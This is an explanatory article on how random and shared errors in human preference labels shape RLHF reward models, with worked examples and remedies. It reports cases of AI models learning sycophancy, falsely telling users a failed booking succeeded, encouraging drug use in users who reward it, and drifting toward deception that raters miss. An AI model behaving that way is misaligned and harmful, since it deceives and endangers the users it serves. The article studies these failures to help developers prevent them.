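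This kind of bias need not favour any side of a debate. Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user about a tax cut, whether the user supports or opposes it. A dataset with equal numbers of supporters and opponents would look balanced, but a reward model trained on it would still learn to reward agreement with the user.

### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for this gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their prompts were factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

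The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

These rates could reflect more than a preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions may have produced responses that differed in style, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favour agreement. One of the prompts they show asks for a favourite colour, and agreeing with the user about that is hardly an error. The reward models are small compared with those AI companies use, though within this limited range the larger ones did no better.

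The team then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. Some match was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, but the pattern might not have held for a new model's answers or for the extreme scores that best-of-N selects. An RLHF-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, as the theory would predict if the rewards in its training favoured agreement overall.

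### Luck in the labels becomes a habit of the policy

The amplification described so far would happen even with unlimited labels. With a limited number, optimisation also amplifies chance patterns in the labels. Suppose the phrase "by symmetry" has no effect on raters, and they compare 20 pairs of equally good proofs in which only one proof of each pair contains it. The proof with the phrase would win at least 14 of the 20 comparisons about 6% of the time. With 14 wins, a reward model that fitted the labels closely would give the phrase an advantage of ln(14/6), or about 0.85.

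If 1,000 unimportant phrases each appear in 20 comparisons, about 58 will gain an advantage of at least 0.85 by chance. Optimisation at strength 10 would then raise the share of proofs containing a phrase with a 0.85 advantage from 1% to 98%. The raters' errors were random, but the reward model trained on them has a fixed preference, which optimisation amplifies like any other. With 2,000 comparisons per phrase, an accidental advantage of this size would be practically impossible.

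Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse. When someone chooses the best of several options by a noisy measurement, the winner is usually both good and lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the measurement overstates the winner's quality:

$$\text{expected overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is how far the best of K draws from a normal distribution typically lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For K = 100, κ is about 2.5.

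Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1 and so do the reward model's random mistakes. The mistakes are independent of quality, and their variance falls in proportion to the number of labels. If a developer picks the best of 100 answers by reward, the formula gives:

| Number of labels | Gain in reward | Gain in true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
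| 10 times as many | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 times as many | 2.52 | 2.49 | 0.03 |

With the original labels, half of the gain in reward comes from random error. More labels lower the gain in reward but raise the gain in quality, so a developer who judged the datasets by the reward they produced would choose the worst one. More labels would not reduce the 0.3 advantage of confident wrong proofs, because it comes from a bias the raters share.

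A developer can separate the two effects by splitting the labels in half and training a reward model on each half. The first model picks the best answers and the second scores them. Random errors in the first half of the labels don't carry over to the second, so the drop from the first model's scores to the second's estimates the winner's curse. A shared preference for a confident tone causes no such drop, because both models learn it.

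This check can miss some mistakes that aren't in the labels. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example about choosing a treatment. The decision maker splits the sample, and the model is accurate on the historical data, which come from randomly assigned treatments. But the model fits a straight line, and the treatment it rates best lies where there are few data points, so it predicts a large benefit when the actual benefit is zero. The same could happen with proofs. If most proofs in the labels use "clearly" no more than twice and a policy learns to use it 20 times, the reward model has to extrapolate to score the policy's answers, and a second reward model may well extrapolate in the same direction.

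### Overoptimisation with noisy labels

In the table, selecting answers by a noisy reward still improves them, but by less than it appears to. Actual reward models, however, often make larger mistakes on unusual answers. Strong optimisation can then lower true quality while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, either unchanged or with a random 25% reversed, and then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers.

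In one experiment, selecting answers by the average score of five small models instead of one stopped quality from falling when the labels were clean, but quality still fell under strong optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All five models were trained on the same labels, so they differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all five learned from the labels, and one model's large overestimate can also dominate the average. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented the decline even with noisy labels, so the models must have differed in many of their worst overestimates. A preference shared by all the raters would probably have appeared in all five models.

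How much do more labels help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the average gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the labels include 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. With 10,000, the limit rises only to 4.5.

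The limit applies even when every label is correct, because labels provide no information about answers unrelated to any that raters have compared. It also implies that developers can optimise harder when they have more labels. If K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and recorded the highest true gain from best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise it by only about 40%.

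They repeated the experiment with randomly drawn labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. The pattern persisted, although the formula fitted slightly less well. They suspect that this noise takes more labels to average out. All of this noise was random error. As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the same model supplied the labels and measured success, so neither study can show the effect of a bias in the labels.

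### Judging fresh answers in every round

A developer can correct many accidental mistakes by collecting new labels after each round of training. If the policy has started writing "by symmetry" everywhere, new raters will see the phrase in thousands of pairs and its advantage will disappear. But raters who share a bias will repeat their mistakes, now on answers that earlier rounds selected because such raters miss their flaws.

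Training discourages misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces those they miss, which one participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* calls adverse selection. Misrepresentations that begin by accident could therefore develop into increasingly sophisticated deception. Having people rate a fixed set of examples would only move the problem, the participant concludes, because the policy will learn to produce misrepresentations that the reward model fails to penalise.

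This can happen in a simple model. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, 10% contain an obvious mistake and 10% a subtle one. Raters accept 70% of correct answers (some are too hesitant to convince them), 10% of those with obvious mistakes and 80% of those with subtle mistakes, which sound more confident. After each round, the policy produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they had among the accepted answers.

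| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Answers that raters accept | Wrong answers that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 1 | 86% | 1.5% | 12% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.2% | 14% | 71% | 79% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 72% | 80% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 73% | 80% |

The first round improves correctness by removing most of the obvious mistakes. After that, correctness declines while approval continues to rise. The false positive rate rises from 45% to 72% in one round, although the raters haven't changed. Wen and colleagues measured a similar increase after RLHF. In this model, the increase happens without any intent to deceive the raters, and the policy doesn't need to understand them.

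Random errors lead to the opposite result. Suppose raters accept 70% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, whatever mistake the wrong ones contain. They start with the same error rates as the raters in the table, but after ten rounds 99.7% of answers are correct.

Random error can still do harm when a developer uses a noisy test to decide whether to keep each round's changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the test's noise. The change passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If most proposed changes are harmful, many of those that pass will have passed by luck.

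Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk users out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened.

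In a therapy-like setting, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged such behaviour in them, while treating the others appropriately. The amplification formula applies to each prompt separately, so a bias in 2% of the feedback can grow wherever the prompt reveals which users have it, even though it hardly affects the average. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

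Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in these experiments is exaggerated. In one setting, they arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience and then rate the model more highly. The study shows that a model can find and learn such behaviour when feedback rewards it, but it can't show how often real users reward it.

### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is one of the few studies to compare different amounts of optimisation on a live product. It describes a chatbot trained partly on a reward model that predicted whether users would react to a message with "Love". A version with moderate weight on this reward received 9.7% more Love reactions than the original, and a version with heavy weight received 28% more. But the heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because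 users tend to respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April, began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and published two explanations.

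OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also from OpenAI, is more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the model's memory of users, and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

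So OpenAI did not attribute the failure to user feedback alone, and it published no experiment that separated the changes. Its explanation is at least consistent with the theory, in which a modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal scores sycophantic answers 0.2 lower than others and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, sycophantic answers are 0.06 behind, and optimisation at strength 10 reduces their share from 20% to 12%. If it makes up 40%, they are 0.08 ahead and their share rises to 36%. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

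OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Evaluations on fixed datasets looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. A small user trial was also positive. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward, so users who liked agreeable answers would have approved of the result. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it.

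## Choosing a remedy for each kind of error

Most published remedies for bad preference labels target random errors. They usually need no gold labels, which makes them cheap, but without those labels they can't correct a mistake that most raters share. To correct a shared mistake, a developer needs to know which feature misleads the raters or find a better way to judge the answers.

### Getting raters to take care

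More labels average out random errors, but at a flip rate of 0.45 a developer needs 100 times as many as with clean labels. If some of the errors come from raters who click without reading, it may be cheaper to get those raters to read the responses.

Developers commonly hide test pairs with known answers among the ordinary pairs and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Suppose a developer hides 20 test pairs and pays the bonus for at least 16 correct answers. A careful rater who gets 90% of such pairs right earns the bonus 96% of the time, while a rater who guesses earns it 0.6% of the time.

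But Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that raters who know about the bonus can choose how hard to work. With 100 test pairs and a threshold of 80 correct answers, a rater whose accuracy slips from 90% to 85% still earns the bonus about 93% of the time. Adding test questions also helps less when raters adjust their effort to the test. If effort were fixed, the variance of the test's outcome would shrink exponentially with the number of questions n, but Liu and colleagues prove that when raters adjust their effort, even the best bonus scheme shrinks it only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n).

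Liu and colleagues recommend test questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary pairs. To find them, they choose the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of six datasets, the model's choices matched more than 90% of the human labels for the most confident tenth of pairs. They then tried such questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Raters who answered all of them correctly were more accurate on the other pairs than raters who missed any, and the gap was wider than with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This shows that the questions can identify careful raters, but not that a bonus makes a given rater more careful.

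Easy test questions measure a rater's care, not her competence. The historian could pass all of them and still have to judge the two proofs by their tone. Harder test questions would reveal the problem, but a bonus wouldn't teach her number theory. Choosing the questions with a reward model is also risky, because if the model has learned to favour a confident tone, the bonus will go to raters who share that bias.

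### Estimating which raters to trust

A developer can also keep all the raters and give more weight to the better ones. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and they err independently. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to follow the best rater alone. But it is hard to tell who the best rater is without gold labels.

Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. It requires several labels on each pair and works in four steps:

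1. Guess the correct label for each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater matches these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who match more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind against gold labels in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. Their own method multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability score for each rater. The score is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who always reverses the correct preference.

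In one dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Scores from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly by true age, and the best reliability model reached 79.2%. In a smaller dataset about which of two passages was harder to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to at most 70.0%.

The gain on faces was probably small because little random error remained. There were many comparisons, and the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age gaps. Some people also look older than they are, and weighting raters can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes about the same face. The reliability models were much more useful when Shejole and colleagues added simulated raters who guessed, always chose the same side or reversed the correct answer. When these raters made up as much as 44% of the pool, the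 ordinary model lost a lot of accuracy, while the best reliability models kept most of theirs.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used the Dawid-Skene approach to prepare labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With five equally reliable raters, a pair with a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as one with a 3–2 vote.

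On MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3%, as judged by an AI. Most other combinations of model, dataset and training method also improved, though a few did slightly worse. Some raters received very low reliability scores only because they had labelled few pairs.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing which raters were reliable. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all labels in the same list position as one person's. Results still mostly improved. They argue that the positions capture real differences in how people labelled. But their method also dropped 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and removing contested pairs may have helped by itself. Dropping the pairs raters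 had marked as least certain gave a smaller improvement, to 36.1%.

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so raters can't be compared with each other. In *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the policy in training provides the second opinion. If the policy gives the labelled answer a probability p of being better, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

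$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 prefers an answer that the policy gives a probability of only 0.2. The label keeps a weight of 0.69. If the policy's probability is 0.05, the weight falls to 0.32, and training mostly favors the other answer. On MultiPref, this weighting raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 36.7% to 41.1%.

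Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which started from models already trained to follow instructions. The danger seems more serious on hard tasks. If a policy already favors confidently worded proofs and one careful rater chooses a valid proof that is worded hesitantly, the method may treat that rare correct label as a mistake and reverse it.

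### Losses that tolerate flips

A third approach changes how training penalises a mismatch with a label. With the usual logistic loss, the penalty keeps growing as the model disagrees more strongly with a label, so a few wrong labels on clear-cut pairs can have a large influence. Nishimori and colleagues instead use losses for which the penalty ℓ(z) for a reward lead z and the penalty ℓ(−z) for the opposite lead always add up to a constant K. With a flip rate of e, the average loss is then

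$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so if e is the same on every pair and below one half, the model that minimises this loss is the same as with clean labels. However, these losses recover only the ranking of answers, not the exact differences in reward.

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

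| Training method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| DPO corrected for the known flip rate | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Sigmoid loss, which tolerates flips | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |

At a 40% flip rate, the sigmoid loss was 2.5 points ahead of ordinary DPO. It was already 1.3 points ahead with no added flips, so only part of this advantage came from tolerating them. Correcting for the known flip rate made almost no difference. Ordinary DPO lost less than 5 points, perhaps because the model could already write good answers before preference training. A simpler test used pairs of handwritten digits and treated the larger digit as better. There, a 40% flip rate cut the accuracy of the logistic loss from 89.8% to 58.3%, while the best flip-tolerant loss reached 70.8%.

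Newer methods try to find the flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A label keeps a weight of 1 if it matches the model's ranking or contradicts it only mildly. Stronger contradictions reduce the weight, and the method treats a label with a weight of 0 as flipped.

In one language-model experiment, researchers compared policies trained on partly flipped labels with a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. When 30% of labels were flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate against that policy fell to 34.5%, while a method that reduces the weight of suspect labels reached 55.1%. But this method caught only about 30% of the flips and wrongly reduced the weight of 11% to 13% of the correct labels. A rival method did equally well on average, although its corrections fell on flipped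 labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so at least part of their advantage must come from something other than finding flips, perhaps from making training less aggressive.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what one label can reveal. Even with the true rewards known, and flipped and unflipped labels equally likely beforehand, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability

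$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where d is the true difference in reward. With a difference of 3, the test is wrong 5% of the time. With a difference of 1 it is wrong 27% of the time, and near zero it is a coin flip. These methods can therefore find flips mainly on clear-cut pairs. They can do little about the close comparisons on which random errors are most common.

### When most raters are wrong together

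All of these methods have to assume that most labels are right. If we reverse every true preference in the Dawid-Skene model and change each rater's accuracy from p to 1 − p, the model gives the observed labels exactly the same probability. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether most raters are right or most are wrong, and the methods assume that the majority is right. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, and start their method from an ordinary DPO fit so that it begins by treating the labels as correct.

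The Dawid-Skene method can discard the only informative labels when most raters share a bias. Suppose four raters always choose the more confident proof, which is valid in half of the pairs, while a fifth checks the mathematics and is right 80% of the time. Only the fifth rater's labels contain information about which proof is valid. But because the other four always agree, the method rates them as nearly perfect and treats their choices as correct. The fifth rater matches those choices half the time, so her estimated reliability is 0.5 and her labels get no weight.

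Giving more weight to unanimous pairs can also backfire. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 88% of the time, so it deserves extra weight. But on a pair where each rater is right only 20% of the time, a unanimous vote is wrong 99.9% of the time. A split vote on such a pair at least shows that someone avoided the others' mistake.

A flip-tolerant loss also fails when raters are wrong more often than right. If they are wrong 80% of the time when the confidently written proof is invalid, the flip rate e is 0.8 and the factor 1 − 2e is −0.6 for those pairs, so training pushes the model towards the wrong proof. The guarantee by Nishimori and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it holds only when flip rates are below one half and don't vary with the answers.

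Luo and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which between 10% and 40% of labels were wrong and the errors followed a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one:

| Training | Angle error, random flips | Angle error, flips that follow a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 0.378 | 0.566 |
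| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |

With feature-dependent flips, their method removed only about 6% of the extra error caused by the wrong labels, and no other method in the comparison did better. None of the methods helped much with the angle under random flips either, but more labels should reduce that error because random flips don't favour any direction. In the last column, more labels would instead give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

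A developer can use a small set of gold labels to estimate each rater's reliability, then weight the raters accordingly on the rest of the dataset. On 40 pairs with gold labels, the four raters who follow tone would be right about 20 times and the fifth about 32 times. This method works only if some raters are more accurate than the tone cue, so it would fail if all five followed tone.

### Correcting for a known feature

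When a developer knows that a feature such as length misleads raters, the simplest correction is to balance the dataset. Suppose raters add 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning for being correct and 0.8 for being longer, and the longer answer is the correct one in half of the pairs and the shorter answer in the other half. Longer answers then win 68% of comparisons. The developer can reduce the weight of those wins until longer and shorter answers win equally often, which subtracts about 0.75 from the longer answer's log-odds on every pair. A reward model that can detect both features and is trained on the reweighted data learns to add about 0.5 for correctness and only 0.05 for length.

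Balancing comparisons so that the longer answer wins half of them overcorrects when longer answers really are better. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, it wins 74% of comparisons, and reducing that to 50% teaches the reward model to penalise length by about 0.27. A better target would be 57%, the rate at which raters would choose the longer answer if they judged only by correctness. Finding that rate requires gold labels for at least a sample of the pairs.

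Balancing also can't make a reward model detect quality. Singhal and colleagues' reward model for WebGPT had learned little besides length, so with balancing it learned almost nothing. Balancing doesn't remove features that correlate with length, either.

A developer can also include the misleading feature in the model of the rater. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, an earlier model in which a rater judges by quality with some probability and otherwise by irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen. The model estimates how strongly each feature sways each rater, then keeps only the quality scores. In their tests it ordered 69.5% of the reading passages correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The approach works best for features that can't matter, such as position. A developer who treated length as irrelevant in legal answers would discard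 some real information about quality.

A developer can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for agreement with a mistaken user. Among all policies that agree with the mistake no more often than the starting model does, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. To get that policy, the developer subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt. In the notation of their amplification formula, the amount is

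$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

if m₁ is greater than m₀, and zero otherwise. If every agreeing answer has a reward advantage of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 at any optimisation strength. When rewards vary, the penalty depends on the strength. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. No penalty is needed at strength 1, but strength 2 requires 0.53 and strength 4 requires 1.25. A developer who trains harder therefore has to recalculate it.

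This penalty only stops agreement from becoming more common. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the mistake, 20% still will after training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Suppose the advantage is 0.3 and a detector misses one in ten agreeing answers. Agreement then rises to 42% at strength 10 and 91% at strength 20, because training makes the answers that the detector missed more common.

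The detector must also identify when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. This may be feasible for common misconceptions. For hard mathematical claims, a system that could reliably do this could have provided the gold labels itself.

### Changing how raters judge

If the developer doesn't know which feature is misleading raters, they can't balance or penalise it. The alternative is to help raters see which answer is correct, so that they have less need to rely on surface features.

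Experts can correct systematic error when ordinary raters lack knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' study, medical students accepted most of the treatment labels that a physician questioned, and more students like them would probably have accepted the same labels. But experts still disagree when they apply different standards, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

More time helps raters who could judge the answer but can't finish checking it, such as the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Tools help when they let raters test the answer itself, at least until a model learns to pass the raters' simple tests.

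#### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with several narrower questions. Even if the historian cannot judge a whole proof, she might be able to find each division and check whether the proof rules out a zero divisor. Suppose she gets this check right 75% of the time, independently for each proof and regardless of its tone. If exactly one of two proofs has the flaw, her answers favour the right proof 56% of the time, favour the wrong one 6% of the time, and tie in the remaining 38%. When her answers do favour one proof, it is the right one 90% of the time. The developer could send the ties to a mathematician.

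A rubric covers only the flaws that its author thought of. If a policy learns to avoid dividing by zero but makes a mistake the rubric doesn't cover, its proofs will still pass. A confident tone can also influence raters' answers to narrow questions, especially vague ones such as "Is the argument rigorous?" Detailed scale descriptions didn't make the psychiatrists' ratings consistent. Tone should have less influence when the questions are about things a rater can point to, such as a particular line of a proof.

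#### Critiques and debate

A model can help a rater by criticising the answers. Judging whether a specific step divides by zero takes much less skill than finding the faulty step, so a good critique can make a hard task manageable for the rater. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and each can point out the other's mistakes.

The value of such help depends on what raters do when the assistant is wrong. Suppose a critic is right on 80% of pairs, and raters who read a correct critique choose the right answer 90% of the time. The table compares two groups that differ only in how they respond to wrong critiques.

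| Rater accuracy when the critic is wrong | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% |

The last column assumes that accuracy is the same on every pair within each group and that raters err independently after reading the critique. A difference of only 4 points in a single rater's accuracy determines whether more labels can eliminate the remaining errors. In the second group, the majority label repeats the critic's verdict, so the developer could have used the critic alone. A developer who tests an assistant should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs the assistant got wrong.

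Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had a model's argument to help them. After the model was trained for approval, they did much worse than guessing when its argument was wrong. Training the model for correctness reduced their accuracy much less. Similarly, a developer could reward a critic for finding planted mistakes rather than for convincing raters.

Debate lets both sides argue, which should reduce the advantage of being the only side heard. It still fails if the wrong side argues more persuasively or if the rater can't follow the correct rebuttal. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of the AI models' advantage came from writing more, so giving both sides the same word limit seems sensible.

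#### Checks that need no rater, and easier tasks

When a program can verify the answer, the developer can leave out raters. This removes the raters' biases but introduces the test's weaknesses, as happened with Wen and colleagues' two easy unit tests. It is much harder for a wrong answer to pass a full set of tests or a formal proof checker, but neither can check whether an explanation is clear.

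A developer can also collect labels only on tasks that raters can judge and rely on the reward model to generalise to harder ones. Suppose that on easy proofs, correctness adds 3 units to a proof's score and a confident tone adds 1. A reward model trained on those labels learns both effects. If it recognises validity equally well on hard proofs, a confident broken proof will score 2 units lower than a hesitant valid one. But if it recognises validity less well there, so that correctness adds only 0.75, the broken proof will score 0.25 higher. Training on easy tasks reduces the relative weight of tone but doesn't remove it, so the developer still needs a few gold labels on hard tasks to check the result.

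### Dividing a fixed budget

Expert labels can be worth buying even when errors are random. If a developer wants to learn whether validity counts, each label provides evidence proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the rater's accuracy. The table shows the most a developer should be willing to pay for a label from an expert who is right 95% of the time, as a multiple of the price of an ordinary label.

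| Accuracy of ordinary raters | Value of one expert label, in ordinary labels |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 5.1 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 55% | 81 |
| 51% | 2,025 |

These figures assume that each ordinary rater makes random errors at the same rate on every pair, and they count only the evidence about a single feature. A few expert labels cover fewer topics and fewer kinds of mistake than many ordinary ones, so a developer should pay somewhat less for expert labels than the table suggests.

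Suppose a developer has $100,000, an ordinary label costs $2, and a mathematician's label costs $200. In an earlier project, ordinary raters were right 55% of the time on similar proofs. They could be like the earlier pool A, equally accurate on every pair, or like pool B, right 90% of the time when the confident proof is valid and 20% of the time when it isn't.

The developer first buys one expert label and five ordinary labels for each of 100 pairs. These labels cost $21,000 and are more than enough to tell the two cases apart. The remaining $79,000 could buy 39,500 ordinary labels or 395 expert ones.

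If the errors are random, the ordinary labels provide about 20 standard deviations of evidence that validity counts, and the expert labels about 18. The ordinary labels also cover 100 times as many pairs, so they are the better ones to buy. Without the test, the developer could have bought 50,000 ordinary labels and had about 22 standard deviations of evidence, so the test reduced the evidence by about a tenth.

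If the errors follow tone, 39,500 ordinary labels would train the reward model to add about 1.8 to a proof's score for a confident tone and 0.4 for validity. A confident broken proof would then score 1.4 higher than a hesitant valid one, and more labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. The 395 expert labels would still provide about 18 standard deviations of evidence for validity, if the experts don't share the bias.

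There may be a better option if the developer has identified tone as the cause. A model could rewrite every proof in the same neutral tone before raters see it. If raters keep the same slight sensitivity to validity, they will be right about 60% of the time, and 39,500 of their labels will provide about 40 standard deviations of evidence, more than twice as much as the experts would. (Rewriting costs something too, and the model mustn't repair or add mistakes.)

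Before spending the rest of the money, the developer can test the rewriting on the 100 pairs that already have expert labels. Five new ordinary labels on each rewritten pair would cost another $1,000. If accuracy on the pairs that used to mislead raters rises from 20% to about 60%, the developer should rewrite the proofs and buy ordinary labels. If it stays below 50%, something other than tone is misleading the raters, and the developer should spend the money on the mathematicians.
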